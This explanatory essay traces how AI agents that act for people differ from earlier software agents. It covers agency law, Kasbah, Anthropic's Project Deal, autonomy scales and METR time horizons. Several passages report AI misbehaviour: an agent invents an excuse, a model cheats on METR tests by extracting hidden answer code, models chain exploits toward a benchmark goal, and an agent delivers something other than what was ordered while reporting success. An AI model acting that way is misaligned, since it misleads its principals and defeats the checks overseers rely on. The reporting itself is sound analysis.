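# AI agents that act on people's behalf: how autonomy, delegation and accountability differ from earlier software agents

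## What it means for software to act on someone's behalf

A software agent is a computer program that acts for a person, an organisation or another program. Examples include shopping bots that compare prices and programs that sell shares when the price drops below a set level. From the 1990s to about 2022, nearly all software agents followed prewritten rules or scripts, or used a narrow skill learned through training for one task. In an AI agent, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses each action while the job is under way, and ordinary software carries it out by sending an email, filling in a web form or running a command. Researchers disagree about how deep this difference goes. With either kind of agent, somebody hands over a job and somebody has to answer for the result. The terms for this arrangement are older than computers, and an example with two people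 is the easiest way to explain them.

### An errand

Suppose an office manager sends an assistant to buy a printer. The manager hands over the company card, sets a $300 limit and lets the assistant choose the printer.

The company is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the assistant acts. The errand is a delegation because the assistant gets a task and some authority to decide how to do it. If the manager had named the store, make and model, the assistant would have had little left to decide. Autonomy is how far the assistant chooses and acts without the manager deciding each step, so an assistant who phones from the store about every box has very little autonomy.

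Authority is what the assistant is allowed to do, which may be less than what the assistant is able to do. If the spending limit is 300 dollars, the assistant has no authority to spend more, even if the card works up to 5,000. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of American agency law, an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action. An assistant who buys a 290-dollar label printer has therefore stayed under the limit but may still have acted without authority, if no reasonable person would have thought the office wanted one.

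Suppose the manager has told the store that the assistant buys for the office, but nobody has mentioned the 300-dollar limit. The assistant then signs for a 900-dollar printer on the office's account. The American Law Institute calls this apparent authority, because the store reasonably believes that the assistant may buy, and that belief comes from something the manager did. The office may well owe the store 900 dollars, even though the assistant broke the duty to stay within instructions. A summary of legal scholarship on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) includes this power to change the principal's legal relations in the definition of agency.

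Accountability applies after the task is done. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a boss, a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the assistant's case, the forum is the manager, the explanation starts with the receipt, and the consequence may only be that someone else is sent next time. Bovens insisted on the possibility of consequences because without it people are only passing on information. He also distinguished accountability from transparency, since a record such as the receipt can be open to inspection without anyone in particular checking it. Liability is the kind of accountability that a court or regulator can enforce.

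When a program takes the assistant's place, there is still a principal, a delegation, some degree of autonomy, and a gap between what the program can do and what it may do. The two differ in accountability. A program can keep a complete log of its actions, but it has no money, job or reputation to lose, so the duty to explain and to bear the consequences has to fall on an identifiable person or organisation. A program also falls outside the American Law Institute's definition of an agent, which requires a person who consents to act for another. Computer scientists borrowed the word, but calling a program an agent does not give it the assistant's legal duties.

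### From mail filters to language models

The borrowing became common in the early 1990s. Computers at the time did nothing until someone typed or clicked, an approach interface designers call direct manipulation. In her 1995 article *Intelligent Software*, Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that untrained users would need to delegate instead, to programs that follow their interests and act on their own. She had already made the case in "Agents that reduce work and information overload", published in a 1994 issue of Communications of the ACM on intelligent agents. She modelled these programs on a personal assistant who learns the job by working alongside the user.

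The 1995 article compares three kinds of agent using the example of an executive who wants every message containing the word "meeting" to go to an assistant as well. In commercial products, the executive wrote that rule and the program followed it. Maes thought that such agents "barely justify the name". Artificial intelligence researchers preferred to give the program facts, such as that the executive has an assistant called George and that assistants should know the boss's schedule. The program could then infer that it should forward the message. Forty years of work on this approach had produced no commercial agent. Maes's own group built programs that tracked what the user did, detected that such messages always went to the assistant, and offered to forward them automatically.

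Robyn Kozierok and Maes tried the learning approach on meeting schedules in 1993. Their agent learned from the user's actions and from direct feedback, and the user could hand over scheduling tasks gradually as trust grew. In their experiment, a group of these assistants became more helpful over time. Near the end of the 1995 article, Maes asked whether users should bear responsibility for what their agents do, but she left the question open.

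Researchers disagreed about what counted as an agent. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) worried that the word might become a "noise" term, and proposed four properties as a relatively uncontroversial minimum. Autonomy meant that the program runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. Social ability meant that it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people. Reactivity meant that it responds to changes in its surroundings in a timely way, and pro-activeness meant that it takes the initiative towards a goal. Some researchers wanted a stronger definition, and described agents in terms of beliefs and intentions.

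One of their examples that is still relevant is the "softbot", or software robot, which works inside a computer by issuing commands and interpreting their output. It makes changes with commands such as mv, which moves a file, and gathers information with commands such as ls, which lists files.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about ten definitions of an agent before proposing their own. By their definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because it turns on the heating and then measures a warmer room. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker usually fails for the same reasons, though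 one that corrects text as the user types might qualify.

Franklin and Graesser accepted a definition of "agent" broad enough to include a thermostat. They also noticed that people use the word in two senses, for one who acts and for one who acts in place of another with permission, and they chose to define the first. Most of the problems with delegation arise in the second sense, where an agent may need permission to spend someone's money, as a thermostat does not.

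The agents people used over the next 25 years were mostly narrow. Web bots indexed pages or compared prices, trading programs bought and sold on preset conditions, and phone assistants such as Siri matched spoken requests to a limited set of functions. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), describes rule-based agents as often robust in the situations they were designed for but brittle in others. Other agents used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to earn a reward. They did very well at specific control tasks but needed large amounts of data for each new one. A language model has already learned from a great deal of internet text, so it can often attempt tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

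Builders then gave the models tools. Early systems, such as ReAct, worked only with text. Later ones can operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, makes it easier to connect new tools. Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent* (2025) lists early products such as customer service agents from Salesforce, a shopping agent from Perplexity and OpenAI's Operator, which could fill in forms and order groceries in a web browser.

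Competent agents needed suitable training as well as tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, attributes much of the progress to training in which developers reward a model for results that a program can check. Agents have improved especially fast at writing software, which is easy to check in this way. Legal work is much harder to check because a qualified lawyer has to read it.

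### An invented bicycle shop

A hypothetical bicycle shop places 200 orders for parts a month, at an average of 150 dollars each, so whatever does the ordering spends about 30,000 dollars of the shop's money each month.

The bicycle shop's earlier program follows one rule: when the stock of a part falls below 5, order 10 from supplier A. It is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's test because it monitors the stock and its orders raise the stock it later reads. The owner can predict what it will do in every case, but it will keep buying from supplier A even if supplier A doubles its prices.

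The invented shop then replaces it with an AI agent. The owner tells the agent to keep the shop stocked cheaply and gives it a mailbox, a web browser and a payment card, but doesn't specify a supplier, threshold or quantity. Each order takes about 20 tool calls, which are individual actions the agent takes through software, such as opening a web page or sending a message. That makes about 4,000 tool calls a month, and the owner won't decide each one.

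### How the agent places an order

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. Reid and colleagues use the term "harness" for the software that runs the loop around the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes of those actions into new input for the model. Other software, called the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this cycle in detail for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the invented shop, the cycle runs as follows.

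1. The harness gathers everything the model needs into one body of text, the prompt. This contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the owner's goal and a record of what has happened so far. In Codex each item carries a role that sets its weight, from "system" at the top through "developer" and "user" down to "assistant", the model's own earlier messages.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model produces either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the latest stock list, which the shop's till emails every night.
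3. The harness executes the request and opens the email. A harness can also stop at this point and wait for a person to approve the action.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt. There are four chains left.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which now requests the chain prices on supplier A's website. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a further tool call.

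Suppose supplier A charges 15 dollars a chain, so ten chains cost 150 dollars. Supplier B charges 12 dollars a chain but sells at least 20 at a time, for 240 dollars. The owner's instruction does not make clear whether "cheap" means the lower price per chain or the lower total, a question that never came up under the old rule. The model has to decide during the job. It picks supplier B, the harness fills in the order form and pays with the card, and the model reports that it has ordered 20 chains for 240 dollars.

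That message ends the loop, but the main output is the order and the payment. Bolin makes the same point about Codex, whose main output is often the code it has changed on someone's machine.

The cycle is old. Bolin's example of a tool call is ls, the same command a softbot used in 1994 to observe its environment. The language model that picks the next command is new. If the invented shop used a model only to read supplier emails, and then followed fixed steps, many builders would call the result a workflow. Willison endorses this usage in *Building effective agents*. It comes from two engineers at the AI company Anthropic, who call a system a workflow if its path is set in advance and an agent if the model directs the path.

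A model can handle only so much text at once, a limit called the context window, and an agent on a long job might make hundreds of tool calls. When the record of the job grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that. Late in a long job, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed record of what it did earlier.

### The parties in the chain

An AI agent involves more parties than the office, assistant and store in the errand. The developer makes the model, the agent builder writes the harness and connects the tools, and the deployer puts the finished agent into use. The user gives the agent requests. A third party is anyone the agent affects who did not choose to use it.

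In the example of the invented shop, the developer is a large AI company and the agent builder is a software firm that sells ordering agents. The shop is the deployer and also the principal, since the agent spends its money. A mechanic who types that the shop is low on chains is a user, but the agent still acts for the shop. Supplier B is a third party, as is a customer whose repair has to wait because the new chains do not fit. One company can hold several of these positions, as OpenAI does when it trains the models and builds Codex.

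Several of these parties contribute to the prompt. In the set-up Bolin describes, OpenAI's server controls the system message, the Codex program supplies the tools and basic instructions, and the user adds further instructions and the request. The "developer" role in that ranking usually belongs to whoever builds the application, so it is closer to the agent builder than to the maker of the model. The limits on the agent also come from different sources. Codex describes to the model a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but the sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

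Careful work by one party can therefore fail because of another. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* attributes an agent's behaviour to the model, the harness, the tools and the environment together, and warns that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefit of a well-trained model. In the invented shop, the owner can look up the one rule that made the old program buy ten chains from supplier A. The purchase of 20 chains from supplier B resulted from the developer's training of the model, the agent builder's standing instructions, the owner's word "cheaply" and the prices on supplier B's website.

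## Telling how an AI agent differs from an earlier program

The bicycle shop's two ordering agents are invented, and the old one follows an unusually simple rule. Selling used goods allows a fairer comparison because it is a real job that people have given to both kinds of agent. In 1996, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a market where programs haggled by formula on behalf of their owners. In December 2025, Anthropic built one where its Claude models did the haggling.

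### Kasbah: selling by formula

Kasbah was a website on which users created agents to buy and sell for them. In *Kasbah*, Chavez and Maes compare a selling agent to a classified ad that looks for buyers instead of waiting for someone to read it. To create one, the user described the item on a web form and set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The user also picked a linear, quadratic or cubic curve for lowering the price, and chose whether the agent had to get approval before closing a deal and whether it should send an email once it had found one. The agents used no artificial intelligence or machine learning.

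The asking price started at the desired price D and reached the lowest price L at the end of the allowed time T. The formula p(t) = D − (D − L) × (t/T)ⁿ gives this behaviour. With n = 1 the price falls steadily, and with n = 3 it stays close to D until late in the period.

Agents could query each other about the item or its current price, or make an offer that the other agent accepted or rejected. On its turn, a selling agent calculated its asking price and chose a possible buyer. It chose buyers it had not yet contacted first, then the one with the highest known price. It offered the item to that buyer's agent at the asking price. If the buyer's agent rejected the offer, the selling agent requested the price that buyer would pay and recorded it.

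In one logged run, an agent had 226 seconds to sell an ace of spades, lowering its price linearly from 100 to a minimum of 50. After 96 seconds, it offered the card at 100 − 50 × 96/226, or about 79, and a buyer's agent accepted. Nineteen seconds earlier, the selling agent had blundered by refusing that buyer's offer of 81 because its formula then gave 83.

Chavez and Maes tried the prototype on people who traded playing cards for play money to build good poker hands. Most of them knew how the agents worked, yet they were disappointed when an agent did something "dumb", such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. They also disliked giving instructions as exact as switching from a cubic price curve to a linear one. A homeowner just tells an estate agent that the house is taking a long time to sell. Many users would have preferred the agent to work out even the desired price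 by looking at comparable items.

A larger trial followed on 30 October 1996, at a symposium with 171 attendees. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes the trial. Each attendee received three objects and 50 units of play money, and wine was on sale at the end of the day for 70 units a bottle. In six hours the attendees created 625 agents, and 510 of them made deals. These agents closed deals without asking anyone, then notified their owners by pager.

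The team had simplified the agents for the event because early tests suggested that people felt uncomfortable handing a sale to an agent whose behaviour was complex and hard to predict. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust might limit such agents more than the technology did. Users changed or deleted agents 6.5 times on average. When somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch, the agents had no way to take it in, but people hurried to change their buying agents' prices, and the price of watches plummeted.

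Kasbah later moved beyond play money. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes a campus version for real buyers and sellers, who still configured their agents in advance.

### Project Deal: selling by conversation

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each had a budget of 100 dollars, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's standing instructions. One participant asked their agent to write like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing.

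The market ran in a channel of the workplace chat program Slack. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary English. People could not intervene once trading began, and the agents did not check with them before agreeing to a deal. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement for real use.

Four copies of the market ran at once, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants later exchanged goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus copies, where agents had closed 186 deals across more than 500 listed items. The deals totaled just over $4,000, about $22 each.

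The comparison between strong and weak models therefore rests on simulated deals in the mixed copies. There, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed copies, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average, a large gap in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to haggle hard made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

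After trading ended, participants saw their results from all four copies without knowing which models had produced them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed copy and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic interprets these results to mean that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage.

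The fairness ratings support that better than the rankings do. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant on a standard statistical test, so the survey could easily have missed a real but modest preference. People also ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone may reasonably prefer a worse-priced bundle because it has a nicer lamp. In ordinary use, though, a seller sees only one result, so the bicycle's owner would see the 38-dollar sale and have no 65-dollar sale to compare it with.

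The market was limited to one office and small sums, so it leaves many questions open. The participants were volunteers who work for the company that makes the agents. They were trading with colleagues and spending their employer's money, so they had little reason to cheat. Every agent ran on a Claude model, so the market provides no evidence about agents from rival companies. A bad purchase cost someone perhaps 20 dollars. Although 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, they had not yet had to do so.

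Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The company re-ran each trading floor dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they were trading for.

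### What changed between the two markets

The 1996 agents at the MIT symposium made binding deals on their own, as the 2025 agents did. A builder can add an approval step to either kind of agent or leave it out, so acting without permission does not distinguish the later agents from the earlier ones.

In the Kasbah market, programmers fixed the method of haggling and users fixed the prices before trading began, so a running agent only had to do arithmetic. In the Project Deal market, the model chose during trading which goods to pursue, what to write, how much to concede and when to stop.

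*AI Insights*, British government guidance, draws the same contrast using an online shop. Ordinary software creates an order, takes the payment and sends the order for distribution, in a sequence that a programmer has written. An AI agent chooses which tools to use as it goes, so it may look for a better price or back-order a missing item without anyone having to foresee and write down every case. The guidance notes that programmers could code this flexibility by hand, but each addition would make the code harder to maintain.

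This is also why a goal can be vaguer. Kasbah's users had to give it numbers, while Project Deal accepted the kind of instruction they had wished for. One participant told her agent to buy something as a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls. But the model has to fill any gaps in the instruction, and another agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

The range of possible actions grew too, though unevenly. A Kasbah agent at the symposium could trade nine types of goods through two types of message. A Claude agent could offer anything that someone could describe in English, including a free day out with an employee's dog, but it could do little beyond writing in one Slack channel. An AI agent with a payment card or a company mailbox can take more kinds of action.

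Testing in advance is harder for the same reason. Anyone who read Kasbah's code could confirm that a selling agent never went below the lowest acceptable price, whatever the other agents did. A model given a price limit in its instructions might still sell below it, although a builder can add ordinary code that blocks such a sale. AI Insights warns that testing each component separately is unlikely to be enough for an AI agent, since the tools may all work while the model picks the wrong one. Testers have to run the whole system repeatedly, as Anthropic did with its book markets, and estimate how often it goes wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that errors can compound, because each unpredictable output may lead to a real action that affects the next decision.

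Failures also differ. A Kasbah agent sold the ace of spades for 79 after a bid of 81, and the log shows both the mistake and the rule that caused it. The revised agents asked for the best buyer's price before making an offer and took the higher figure. With that change, the card would have sold for about 83, because the buyer's limit had risen in the meantime.

No faulty line of code explains why the bicycle sold for 38 dollars. The sale looked ordinary, and only a comparison with the other copy of the market showed that a better one was possible. Another Claude agent, arranging the outing with the dog, explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. It had made up the move, but the message read like any other friendly one. Earlier programs could also fail without anyone noticing, as the invented shop's old rule would if supplier A doubled its prices. But a wrong rule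 fails the same way each time, which gives people a chance to find it.

### Scoring both markets

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes four scales for describing AI agents, each running from 0 to 5. A single scale from "program" to "agent" would hide some of the differences between systems.

One scale for autonomy adapts a well-known one for self-driving cars. At level 1 the system performs a single automated task, and at level 3 it does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions. At level 4 it does everything by itself under certain conditions, and at level 5 it operates without oversight.

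Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings, scored by the size of its effects and the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with minor effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a "mediated" environment where people have to carry out the results, and 3 in the physical world. Intermediate effects add one point to these scores, and comprehensive effects add two. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment.

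At the lowest level of goal complexity, an agent pursues one goal directly. At level 3 it breaks a goal into parts, and at level 4 its success depends on balancing and ordering many parts. Level 5 agents also generate goals of their own without limit. For generality, a level 1 agent works in a single speciality, a level 3 agent works in several different fields, and a level 5 agent covers the whole range of human mental work.

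Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored the first three systems below. The last two rows apply their definitions to the two markets.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Kasbah at the 1996 symposium | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
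| Project Deal | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The two markets score the same on efficacy because people had to hand over the goods in both. An agent's power over the world depends on the tools it receives, and a language model alone does not increase it. The same model can therefore have a different profile in another product. The invented shop's new agent pays by card and would probably score 3, although the scale has no obvious place for a payment that is neither simulated nor physical and takes effect without a person in between.

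The wide gap in autonomy is the least secure result in the table. Kasbah gets a 1 because it performed one task, haggling over one item, but it would get a 3 by the reasoning Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied to AlphaGo. AlphaGo also performs one task, and they gave it a 3 because it chooses its moves without oversight while people start and end the games.

The markets differ more clearly in goal complexity. A Claude agent had to sell several things, look for others to buy, and divide one budget among its purchases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both interpreting vague objectives and generating new goals at level 5, but the agents in Project Deal interpreted vague objectives without needing to generate new goals. They also point out that complex goals are harder to check. A tester can compare a document summary with one written by a person, but nobody had a correct list of trades for the San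 Francisco office to compare with the agents' trades.

Other scales use the same numbers differently. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) rates its agents, which sent emails and ran commands, at level 2 on a scale by Mirsky. Level 3 on that scale requires an agent to recognise when a job exceeds its competence and hand it to a person, which these agents could not do reliably. A claim of "level 3 autonomy" therefore means little unless the seller names the scale.

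Autonomy is also easy to confuse with skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates the two, but finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. In Project Deal, the Haiku and Opus agents had the same freedom to act, but the Haiku agents made worse use of it, so a capability test would have been a poor measure of their autonomy.

### How new are AI agents?

In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that the industry has relabelled an old idea. The four properties that Wooldridge and Jennings listed in 1995 already cover AI agents, and researchers later developed standard languages for agents to communicate in and methods for negotiation, trust and reputation. In one of IBM's examples of "agentic AI", a system coordinates a home's thermostat, lights and appliances to save energy. Botti replies that this is a multi-agent system, a kind of system researchers have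 studied for decades. Developers who don't know that research may repeat its mistakes.

Kasbah's agents had all four properties in the classic definition, so that definition does not distinguish them from the agents in Project Deal. Chavez and Maes expected that deceitful agents would one day try to cheat honest ones, and suggested that regulator agents might patrol the market. At the symposium, some people's agents together bought more than their owner could pay for, because no agent kept track of the owner's total spending. Someone who runs several AI agents on one bank account could have the same problem.

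Botti also concedes that language models are "a leap in capability" over an agent with a fixed library of plans. This capability makes some of the older solutions harder to apply. A standard agent language lets software check that a message is a valid offer, but Project Deal had no such protocol, and its agents mixed offers with cowboy talk and made-up excuses. Builders could require a formal format for offers and let the model converse freely otherwise, roughly as Botti recommends.

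The opposite view is that AI agents have a new kind of agency. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), an article from BI Norwegian Business School, holds that earlier systems pursued goals that people gave them, while the new ones evaluate and revise their own. It expresses this as G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ, E(t)), where the next goal depends on the current goal G, the observed situation S, the gap Δ between intended and actual results, and constraints E such as time limits or safety rules. In its example, an agent surveying research on agentic AI in finance finds few papers, so it changes the goal to a survey of agentic AI in general with a subsection on finance.

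Kasbah's agents could not have done that, because they could change their prices but not their goals. Still, the agent in the example did not set its own goal, since the new survey is an attempt to satisfy the original request. A human assistant might make the same change, though a careful one would ask first. The article is also inconsistent about how sharply agentic AI differs from earlier agents. It denies that agentic AI is an incremental extension of them, but its timeline describes the latest stage as a convergence of older strands and not "a discrete technological leap".

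Agents with no task at all would provide better evidence. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) tested such agents and found that those on two OpenAI models always set about producing something, while an agent on Claude Opus consistently turned to philosophical questions about itself. So an agent can take up an activity that nobody assigned. But the behaviour was stable for each model, and the study attributes it to training on human text, so it looks more like a habit than a purpose the agent has adopted. In Project Deal, the agent made its most independent-looking purchase, the ping-pong balls, after a person told it to buy itself a present.

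Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, rejects altogether the idea that AI agents are autonomous. In philosophy, autonomy can mean living by norms one has given oneself. Fenoglio argues that people set an AI agent's objectives, limits and stopping conditions, and that only people can be challenged about the result and made to bear the consequences. An agent may reach its objective by an unexpected route, and faster than anyone can follow, but Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". Fenoglio applies the argument to a July 2026 incident in which models under evaluation chained together unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark goal. In Fenoglio's view, the models were still optimising a goal that people had set, and the failure was one of containment.

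This is compatible with the agents in Project Deal having a lot of practical autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise do not require an agent to have anything like human mental states. The difficulty with Fenoglio's position is that standing in a practice of mutual criticism is a social position, so no test of what an agent can do, however capable it became, would count for or against its having that standing. Fenoglio's position therefore bears on who has to answer when an agent overspends, but it does not help a shop owner predict whether the agent will. Whether accountability could ever pass to a machine is a separate dispute.

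Botti's position fits the evidence from the two markets best of the three, provided the concession about capability is given full weight. The concept of an agent has hardly changed since 1996, but what the person in charge can know in advance has changed a great deal. Even if the Norwegian article's larger claim fails, its survey example illustrates the practical risk that an agent may deliver something other than what its principal ordered and report success.

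### Questions for a product sold as an agent

Companies sell very different products under the name "agent". The answers to a few questions will usually show what a buyer is getting.

1. **What chooses the next step while the job is running?** A fixed sequence makes the product a workflow and not an AI agent, even if a language model carries out every step in it.
2. **What can it reach?** Reid and colleagues call this the action space: the agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can talk to. A product that only drafts text for a person to send has a small one, whatever model it uses.
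3. **How exact do the instructions have to be?** A form with prices and dates suggests an earlier kind of agent. If the product accepts "keep the shop stocked cheaply", the buyer should ask how it settles what "cheaply" means, and whether it ever checks with the user.
4. **When does it stop for a person?** The seller should be able to list the actions that need approval and say whether the model or ordinary code enforces the list. An agent that decides for itself when to ask may fail to notice that it should.
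5. **How did the seller test it?** For fixed rules, a list of cases and correct outputs may be enough. For an AI agent the buyer needs results from many complete runs, on the same model and tools that the product will use.
6. **How would anyone find out that it had done the job badly?** An error message covers crashes. For a bicycle that sold too cheaply, the owner needs a record of the agent's actions and some independent idea of what the bicycle was worth.

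## Deciding what to hand over and how much freedom to give

People could delegate to most earlier software agents only what someone had written down as a rule. The invented bicycle shop could automate "below 5, order 10" because the rule covers every case the program will meet. An AI agent will attempt almost any job its owner can describe, including jobs it does badly, so the owner has to decide which jobs not to delegate. That decision depends first on the task, since some jobs are poor candidates for any agent, and then on the agent's record on similar work. How much freedom to allow depends on both.

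### Judging the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven properties of a task that affect how to delegate it. The most useful for a first decision are criticality, uncertainty, verifiability and reversibility.

Criticality is how much the task matters and how bad the consequences of failure would be. Uncertainty is how unclear the situation, the inputs or the chances of success are. Verifiability is how little effort it takes to check the result. Software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so whoever asked for it does not need to trust the agent that wrote it. Nobody can check open-ended research that way, so it calls for a highly trusted agent or labor-intensive oversight. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Drafting an email changes nothing, but sending it, making a financial trade or deleting a database may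 be impossible to undo.

When a person has to check an agent's work depends on whether the action can be undone. The owner of the invented shop can check orders as the boxes arrive if wrong parts can be returned, but has to check before the agent pays if the supplier refuses returns.

Two of the other properties matter to a small business. Contextuality is how much background a task requires and how sensitive that background is. A task that requires the shop's bank statements exposes more sensitive information than one that requires only the stock list. Subjectivity is how far success depends on taste. When an agent designs a logo, a person has to keep telling it what they like, however well it can draw.

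A single job often includes tasks that differ widely on these properties. Keeping the shop stocked includes comparing prices, which changes nothing and which the owner can check by opening two web pages. It also includes paying for parts, which the shop can sometimes send back. If a supplier offers a discount for a one-year contract, the job may also include signing one, and a bad contract could cost the shop thousands of dollars. The owner can have the agent compare prices and still handle any contracts personally.

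Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorously monitoring an AI agent is expensive, so a human may be cheaper for some high-consequence tasks.

### How difficult a job can the agent do?

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time.

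METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR fits a curve of roughly the form P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)) to the agent's results, where P is the chance of success and t is the time a person takes to do the task. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of t at which P equals one half, so log t = a/b. The 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

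Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few long enough tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 out of 228 that take people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

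Cheating made the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

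For someone handing over work, the cheating matters more than the number. A check is useful only if the agent cannot tamper with it. If the invented shop judged its agent by the stock list and let the agent edit it, the agent could pass by entering ten chains it never bought.

METR has since made its tests harder. Its November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; summarised in Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Gains continued on tasks where software can check the answer. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's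 earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

A task that is hard to check is riskier to delegate, because the agent is more likely to do it badly and the owner is less likely to notice.

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project.

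Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any one model's score. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times, however, could change an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way.

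Horizons look far shorter on companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a broad capability index and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of task, so it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it is a good reason not to assume that models can handle office tasks as long as their METR horizons.

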